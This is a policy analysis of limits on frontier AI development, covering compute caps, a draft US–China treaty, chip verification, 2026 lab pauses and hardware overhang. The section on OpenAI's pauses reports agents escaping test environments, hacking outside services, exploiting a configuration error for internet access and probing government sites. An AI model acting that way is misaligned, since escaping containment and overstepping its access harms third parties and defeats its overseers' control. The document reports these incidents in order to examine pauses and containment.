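Compliance will probably cost little compared with training. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends $5 million on tests and paperwork for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. That adds less than 4% to the cost of the final run. If the final run accounts for a tenth of the compute spending behind the model, the extra cost is about 0.4% of that spending. Even $50 million would be a modest expense for a frontier developer. Having to wait for tests or approval could matter more, because competitors keep improving in the meantime.

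The largest published estimate of the cost of AI rules comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that opposes many of them. Its chief economist calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) attributes $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if those assumptions are right, the estimate is about how quickly businesses use AI, not whether laboratories would build better models sooner.

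CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, also argues that conflicting state rules could drive some services out of some states, and that small companies would suffer most. That is plausible for a small firm selling an AI product in all 50 states. But the frontier laws apply only to developers who can afford very large training runs, and California and New York impose their strictest requirements only on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

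### Bills that would stop large training runs

A bill now before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ FLOP, or deploy one that wasn't already public.

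This pause would affect leading developers immediately, because they already train above that level. It would also stop them from improving finished models with reinforcement learning, since the bill covers changes to existing systems. Its length would depend on how quickly the government could hire staff and agree on rules. After the pause, developers would need government authorisation to build such models and approval to release them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

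The bill remains in committee, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Trump resists anything that might hinder the AI industry, so even a united Democratic party couldn't enact a training ban without his consent or many Republican votes.

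Milder bills have better prospects but still meet resistance. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would address risk disclosure, audits and incident reports for developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its sponsors are still deciding how far it should override state laws. A Republican bill in Utah with the same threshold would have required safety plans and incident reports, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Neither bill would limit the size of a training run.

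### A treaty to cap training

A national ban would leave developers in other countries free to continue, so some researchers have drafted international agreements. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would set up an emergency hotline and a review conference at least once a year. A much longer one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would adopt the agreement's fifteen articles first, and other countries could then join.

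The draft limits both training runs and hardware. Anyone could own up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without supervision. Owners of larger clusters would have to move them into declared facilities or accept monitoring on site. The last column below shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each training limit at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
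|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run | A week to two years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a finished model | Ban | More than 10 weeks |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than two years |

GPT-4.5 took 100 to 600 times as much training compute as the draft's cap allows, and even DeepSeek's V3 took three times the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. Under the draft, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

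The hardware limit makes it impractical to break the main cap in secret on a small cluster, because training the model would take two years. The limit on further training is easier to break, since a legal, unsupervised cluster could exceed it in under three months.

A technical body would enforce the rules and could authorise exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests. The draft also does not restrict research on narrow applications. But it would stop progress towards humanlike AI as well as superintelligence. Nobody can predict what a large training run will produce, and Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can automate AI research, which is itself long, skilled professional work.

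### Finding hidden chips

Countries would have 120 days to register and consolidate their larger chip clusters. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning declared work. They could also limit the speed of the links between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does, so slow links could prevent training while still letting the chips answer users. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to keep them from disappearing. Whistleblowers who exposed violations could claim asylum.

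Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that most methods for verifying international agreements on AI need years of research before they are ready. If governments let foreign inspectors in, the inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, and such visits can often substitute for the missing technology.

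The cap is also so low that breaking it takes few chips. About 290 H100s can do a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, so a cluster of 290 might go unnoticed. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000 chips for the same 100 days, in one place or spread across many linked sites. Inspectors could enforce a ban on today's largest runs much more reliably than a ban on runs just above the cap.

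Despite US export controls, smugglers had brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, over 2,000 times as many as such a run would need. A treaty would have an advantage over these controls, because the Chinese government would have agreed to help find the chips. But a government that wanted to cheat could hide chips in military sites, where foreign inspectors have the least access.

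Distributed training, in which many separate clusters work on one model, would make hidden chips more useful. Scher and Thiergart worry that it could force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres. To address this, the draft treaty limits the memory and connections of unsupervised clusters and bans research that would improve the technique.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

A limit measured in FLOP restrains abilities only as long as a given ability keeps requiring the same compute. If the compute needed for some level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

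C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

At the standard estimate of threefold progress a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and would fit under MIRI's cap in just over four. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, while Patel and Han's experiments with small models at fixed compute imply 1.57-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed in two years (FLOP) | Time until 10²⁵ is enough | Time until 10²⁴ is enough |
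|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months | 13 months |

The slower rates are the better guide to the effects of a working cap, since much of the faster progress probably depended on growing compute. Even so, it is hard to plan around a cap that holds back today's best models for ten years at one rate and two years at another.

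Regulators can lower a training limit as methods improve. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body do so immediately for up to 30 days, but the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change longer. Lower limits also require closer monitoring of hardware. If 16 H100s were a safe limit today and training methods became three times as efficient each year, the equivalent limit would fall below one H100 within three years. If efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, this would take a little over six years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it proved feasible.

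A single discovery could also undo years of planning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at a threefold yearly rate. Distillation from large existing models, which the draft leaves in use, offers another shortcut. Inspectors could refuse to approve distillation runs above 10²² FLOP, but they wouldn't see smaller ones.

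Reporting thresholds weaken in the same way, and they also start to cover less important models. The compute used in frontier training grows about fivefold a year, so training runs that were once exceptional become routine but must still be reported. Meanwhile, developers can build a model as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2023 with too little compute to require reporting.

### What researchers can discover under a cap

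A cap on compute might remain effective if it also stopped researchers from finding better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this by examining how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that developers used in the main training runs of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models on which they were based. For each innovation, he read the paper that introduced it, added up the compute for all the paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. These are some of the entries.

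| Innovation | Year | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training data and settings among chips | 2019 | Negligible | 51 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do the Transformer's arithmetic | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| DeepSeekMoE, a mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | Not reported |
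| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to guess several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not reported |

Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check the result. Some still needed many chips, because they were ways of coordinating large clusters.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls won't either.

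However, the requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used to develop each new one grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year. Both grew faster than the computing power a dollar buys, so researchers were spending more on experiments. If the trends continue until 2028, the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress.

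His data suggest that a strict cap would already hurt research more than the average implies. All eight innovations from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2, so that cap would have blocked all of them in their original form. The estimate for eight H100s rests on older papers, because only 23 of the papers described their hardware in enough detail and none of those were from 2024.

Published papers describe the experiments that worked, but researchers may have used far more compute on failed ideas and early exploration. An innovation may also need large tests before a developer will trust it in an expensive run, and many of the original papers report no such tests. Barnett therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The figures may still exceed what researchers would have needed, since people with plenty of chips have little reason to economise. A cap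 would encourage smaller experiments and ideas that suit small models.

He also left out private methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything done to a model after its main training run. Another weakness is that he counted each innovation equally, although the Transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Its inventors needed only one machine with eight chips, but its advantage grows with the size of the run, so a researcher under a cap could discover it without ever seeing most of the benefit.

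Even with these omissions, the study shows that a cap on the size of each training run does little to restrict research that consists of many small runs. For each of the 36 innovations, all the experiments in its paper together used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's cap would have allowed every published experiment, though inspectors would have had to approve any run above 10²² FLOP.

### Limits on research itself

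MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered clusters, and work on better AI chips or ways to make them. An international office would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which is banned. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research.

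Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier models. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique in one would suggest that someone had done illegal research.

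If both sets of rules held, they would slow progress toward humanlike AI far more than either could alone. Freezing training compute without restricting research would probably leave between an eighth and a little under half of the recent pace, depending on how much improvements in methods depend on scale. The research rules are meant to reduce that remaining progress. Any estimate of how much they would eliminate is a guess, because one person can work on an algorithm without a visible supply chain.

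### Enforcement, lost benefits and freedom of inquiry

Opponents of strict US limits often warn that other countries would overtake the United States. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company could catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a US–Chinese agreement without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before others reached the frontier. They therefore propose making the treaty global. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists sanctions and visa bans against countries that refuse to join, and cyber or military attacks on their AI facilities as a last resort.

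The threat of force is least credible against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and each could veto the treaty's main decisions. Short-notice inspections need the approval of both, so either could block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on its own spies. Either could also leave the treaty with a year's notice. Supporters reply that countries would comply out of self-interest once their leaders believed superintelligence might kill everyone. That would make the treaty stable in the situation it was written for, where leaders hold this belief, but leaders who doubt the danger would have little reason to sign.

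A cap would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. The exceptions would protect a system that reads medical scans, but would do less for a general AI scientist meant to find new drugs, because that requires the broad ability the treaty is designed to prevent. Whether a cap is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts' estimates of that differ by orders of magnitude.

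The limits on research conflict most directly with freedom of inquiry. Governments have restricted research before. Under a 1946 American law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone discovers it, even if that person works outside government. In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy rule violates the right to free speech, so the law is a weaker precedent for restricting AI research than it appears.

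AI research is also much harder to separate from ordinary science. A better optimisation method or a more efficient chip could improve a language model and help forecast the weather. MIRI wants narrow rules with little effect outside AI, but concedes that they might have to be broad within it. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend these restrictions because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the cap.

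Critics also fear that a government able to track chips and question researchers would abuse that power. Scher and colleagues answer that uncontrolled development could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people, a worse concentration of power. Only people who think superintelligence is near will find this reply persuasive, because everyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative danger.

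### What governments could lose by waiting

A government that doesn't want a cap today may want one later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes fifteen developments that could make a cap harder to impose. Some could be reversed, for example if a company lost its political influence or a country changed its position on inspections. Others, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse.

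Training a model leaves many more traces than running one. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A developer that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to another country. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

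He proposes that governments find out where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres. He also proposes that they keep chip factories concentrated in a few places, make developers report new capabilities, and begin exchanging information with rivals. He doesn't call for an immediate halt, and these measures would barely slow training by themselves. They would also help a government that only wanted to enforce safety rules.

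Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point after which restraint becomes impossible, and concludes that governments should act early. This argument would have applied equally well five years ago and would still apply five years from now, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on keeping the option of restraint open. Cheaper measures, such as keeping records of large chip sales, are easier to justify this way than a cap.

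One of the changes he warns about has already begun. MIRI's draft treaty lets people run existing models freely because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to contribute much to AI research. A year later, Anthropic reported that AI was doing 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision. If that figure is roughly right, interviews with human researchers would miss a growing share of the work, and a treaty signed now would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

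## Pauses in research, and what happens after them

No law has yet stopped a large training run, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their own work. Those pauses lasted days or weeks and most research continued, so we can learn little from them about a long, general halt. Biologists have worked under longer restrictions. We can also use simple arithmetic to work out how much lost time AI developers could make up after a halt.

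### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

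No leading developer complied. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5, but it hadn't stopped any work because of the letter. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, whose largest version took more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 by outside estimates. Musk announced xAI in July.

The request was also hard to comply with, because nobody could tell before training whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Developers who were behind could have spent the six months catching up while still complying.

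In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a pause in 2023 made little sense. The models of that year were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. His argument doesn't address the regulators and auditors that the signatories also wanted time to set up.

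### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then cleared each job separately, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

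OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It didn't say when that hold began, but if it began in late July, it lasted about five weeks.

A separate concern, about cyberattacks, slowed work on OpenAI's next model, Astra. On 7 August, the company judged that Astra might be able to carry out advanced attacks without human help, and it kept many Astra jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of cyber risks.

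OpenAI stopped some of its riskiest training, but smaller training runs, evaluations and customer products continued, and the company stressed that the pause hadn't halted all research. In mid-August, with the largest run still on hold, the number of experiments per researcher reached the highest level OpenAI had recorded, according to Fortune (2026). The typical researcher was then using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents.

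OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch AI gave it 167 points on its capabilities index, 17 more than GPT-5 had scored 13 months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly above the recent trend of 14. But Astra had probably finished most of its training before July, so its score is weak evidence of how much the pause slowed progress.

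Some of the slowdown will last. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers. Chip capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, so this overhead offsets about ten weeks of growth for the affected work.

The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Early reports, including KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to other incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet.

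OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It didn't announce this until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked the repairs. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the company expects to need more pauses.

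In the autumn, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more work to meet the company's safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports. Customers waited about 11 weeks between Astra releases. The two halts in reinforcement learning account for at most 25 days of lost training, and the safety problems with GPT-6.1 might have delayed its release anyway.

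### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has postponed a training run, though no incident prompted the delay. It had planned to begin pretraining, the main training run, for its next model in November 2026, but has moved the start to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights, or parameters, from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

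The delay freed staff for security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in Anthropic's internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new models.

Anthropic kept releasing products for most of the autumn. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. It also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or can check when it begins. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so it probably did move the date.

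Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Any effect on the abilities of Anthropic's models won't be visible until 2027, and it may be smaller than six weeks of lost progress, since Anthropic will have more chips and better methods when it starts.

### Calls for a slower pace

Some people in the AI industry want policies that slow progress. In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter calling for preparations to "pace the frontier". The letter set off a debate about when slowing down would be wise, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed that question in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

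Amodei went further in September, saying that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6–12 months a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over much of the internet. His plan starts with outside evaluators who have almost the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with countries such as China. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, though he doesn't propose halting training.

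On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. These measures check how carefully a company works but don't require it to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators, but writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories have not given full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

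Amodei's second essay proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. After training a frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

A short wait delays research only slightly at present. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the previous one did, researchers who go without it for 14 days lose a little over two days of work at the faster pace, and those who wait 90 days lose 15. The wait would matter much more if AI could build its own successor in a few days. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, but a 90-day wait would allow only four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14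 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that dangerous abilities might arrive after six more generations of Claude, and the waits would then add only 12 weeks in total.

The effect of a waiting period also depends on how much AI already contributes to research. METR credits AI assistance with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes his company's acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If he is right, a waiting period would slow OpenAI less.

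Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on a ceiling for capability and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. One possible measure of capability is a model's loss in predicting text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks unfamiliar abilities may appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

Unlike a compute cap, a ceiling like this doesn't weaken as methods improve, because it applies to the result of training. But laboratories use different data, which makes their losses hard to compare, and reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without changing the loss measured after pretraining. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed limits that change over time. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their complaint that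 the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Google hasn't visibly slowed down. It has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same article quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei's plan relies on regulators nobody has made trustworthy. He also expects the largest laboratories to write rules that shut out smaller competitors.

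Amodei opposes a complete pause. He considers it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies only if the United States pauses alone. He asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that every country joined. He also says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei is confident that AI can be made safe, or that Anthropic would notice if it couldn't.

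### Three restrictions in biology

Biologists have more experience of pausing research. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976.

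By 1978, researchers working with Genentech had engineered bacteria to make human insulin. They used an artificial gene, which the guidelines restricted less than a natural one. A competing Harvard team that wanted to use the natural human gene had to take its experiments to a high-security laboratory in England. It's hard to say how much sooner insulin would have come without restrictions, but the moratorium doesn't seem to have held the field back for long.

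The restriction on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities, lasted longer. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. This interrupted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them. After the pause ended in December 2017, the most sensitive projects still needed a new kind of review, and two influenza teams didn't get approval until about a year later. The effect on total output, or on where scientists chose to work, is hard to measure because so few teams do this work.

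Stem-cell research provides better data on the effects of restrictions. From August 2001 to March 2009, the US government funded work on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines already existed when the policy began. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) compared how often American and foreign scientists built on earlier papers. They estimated that American output fell 35–40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003.

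Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery. Private donors and states could still pay for work on newer cell lines, and California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. A few scientists left the United States, including Roger Pedersen, who moved from San Francisco to Cambridge, England. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan found a way to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells similar to embryonic stem cells, without using embryos.

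| Restriction | Length | Whom it bound | Where the likeness to AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 7 months | Scientists who chose to comply | Almost nobody had products or investors to protect |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | 38 months | Teams with US federal grants | Private money pays for frontier AI |
| Stem-cell funding limits | 7 years and 7 months | Teams with US federal grants | Scientists could move without moving a huge data centre |

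OpenAI's pauses were most like the 1974 moratorium, because the company stopped specified experiments and resumed them once it had better containment. But containment worked well for recombinant DNA partly because the organisms turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared, whereas AI developers expect their models to become better at escaping.

The stem-cell case suggests that a restriction in one country would slow AI research there at first, until researchers found other money, partners and methods. Large training runs would be harder to move than people, since they need a huge stock of chips and the power to run them. Small experiments could move with the researchers, though, and Barnett warns that researchers might go to countries that refuse inspections. He thinks governments would need some limits on research itself to restrain AI for more than a few months.

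### What happens when chips pile up

Biologists resumed work after a moratorium with roughly the same equipment as before, but AI developers could resume with far more chips. A stock of chips larger than current training uses, called a hardware overhang, lets developers make up part of the lost time very quickly.

Suppose the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, each independently of the other. Effective compute then grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year. Researchers stop improving algorithms and developers stop large training runs for a year, while factories keep making chips. When work resumes, algorithms are no better than before, but developers can use 2.5 times as many chips. Effective compute is a third of what it would have been, and the remaining delay is

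delay = ln 3 / ln 7.5 = 0.545 years, or about 6.5 months

The bigger stock of chips has made up the other 5.5 months. If chip growth instead stops for a year while algorithmic work continues, algorithms improve threefold but developers miss the 2.5-fold growth in chips. The lasting delay is then ln 2.5 / ln 7.5 = 0.455 years, or about 5.5 months. The table starts with effective compute at 1 and ignores the time a training run takes.

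| What stops for a year | Just before the end of the year | When work resumes | A year later | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 7.5 | 56.3 | None |
| Algorithmic work and large runs | 1 | 2.5 | 18.8 | 6.5 months |
| Growth in chips | 3 | 3 | 22.5 | 5.5 months |
| Large runs only | 1 | 7.5 | 56.3 | None |
| All of these | 1 | 1 | 7.5 | 12 months |

The fourth row is the most relevant to the pauses people have tried or proposed. The 2023 letter asked developers to stop training the most powerful models but let them keep improving their methods. Anthropic's delay is similar. By this calculation, a run that starts six weeks late can have about 26% more effective compute, which matches the growth expected in that time. The delay gives Anthropic time to improve security but need not put its later models behind schedule.

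These results change if gains from algorithms depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues' curves suggest that between half and two thirds of algorithmic progress, on a log scale, came from gains that grow with the size of training runs. If the share is half, the threefold yearly improvement is a 1.73-fold gain from new ideas multiplied by a 1.73-fold gain from applying existing ideas at larger scale.

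If research stops for a year while the stock of chips keeps growing, we lose only the new ideas from that year. The gain from scale still arrives with the first large run on the bigger stock, so the lasting delay is ln 1.73 / ln 7.5 of a year, or 3.3 months. A year without chip growth causes a delay of 8.7 months, because we lose both the added chips and the gain from scale.

| Share of algorithmic progress that needs growing compute | Delay from a year without research or large runs | Delay from a year without chip growth |
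|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Half | 3.3 months | 8.7 months |
| Two thirds | 2.2 months | 9.8 months |

The more algorithms depend on compute, the less a research pause delays humanlike AI unless chip growth stops as well. The delay could shrink further once research resumed, because the easiest new ideas would still be undiscovered and researchers would have more chips to test them on. It could grow if research teams broke up during the pause, or if chipmakers cut production because they expected fewer orders.

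### Does overhang make pauses dangerous?

Some people oppose pauses because they think the risk of a sudden jump in AI's abilities afterwards outweighs the benefit of the delay. If AI improves steadily, people can see each new ability while it is still weak and prepare for the next. After a pause, one training run could bring several months of progress at once. Altman made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), suggesting that developing advanced AI sooner might make its later progress more gradual because fewer chips would have accumulated.

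In the worked example, though, a pause never makes AI more capable on a given date than it would otherwise have been. After a year without research or large runs, effective compute jumps from 1 to 2.5, but it would have reached 7.5 without the pause. The jump makes up only 5.5 of the 12 months of ordinary progress lost. A pause is therefore more dangerous than no pause only if the harm from the speed of the change outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

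What happens after a pause depends on what people can do during it. Safety researchers can study existing models, and Amodei thinks they can learn far more from these than from the models of 2023. Companies can fix weaknesses in their security, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and governments can write rules. But some problems may appear only in more capable models, and researchers would face those all at once after the pause.

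An overhang already exists, too. In 2025, a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power, while OpenAI had about 11%. If OpenAI had used all its chips for one run, it could have trained with over four times as much compute, a bigger jump than a year of accumulated chips would allow. But those chips were serving customers and running experiments, and many of the chips added during a pause would be too. A developer that didn't want to disappoint its customers therefore couldn't put its whole stock into training as soon as the pause ended.

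The objection is stronger against a pause by one country. While its developers waited, its competitors would keep improving their chips and methods. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-year pause could erase that lead before the stored chips helped American laboratories recover. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger and the risk manageable.

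Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production during a pause, or by letting training runs grow in stages afterward. Limiting production would also lengthen the delay. Staged growth would require inspectors to keep measuring training after the pause had formally ended, when developers with idle chips would have the most to gain from cheating.

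## What the constraints do to forecasts

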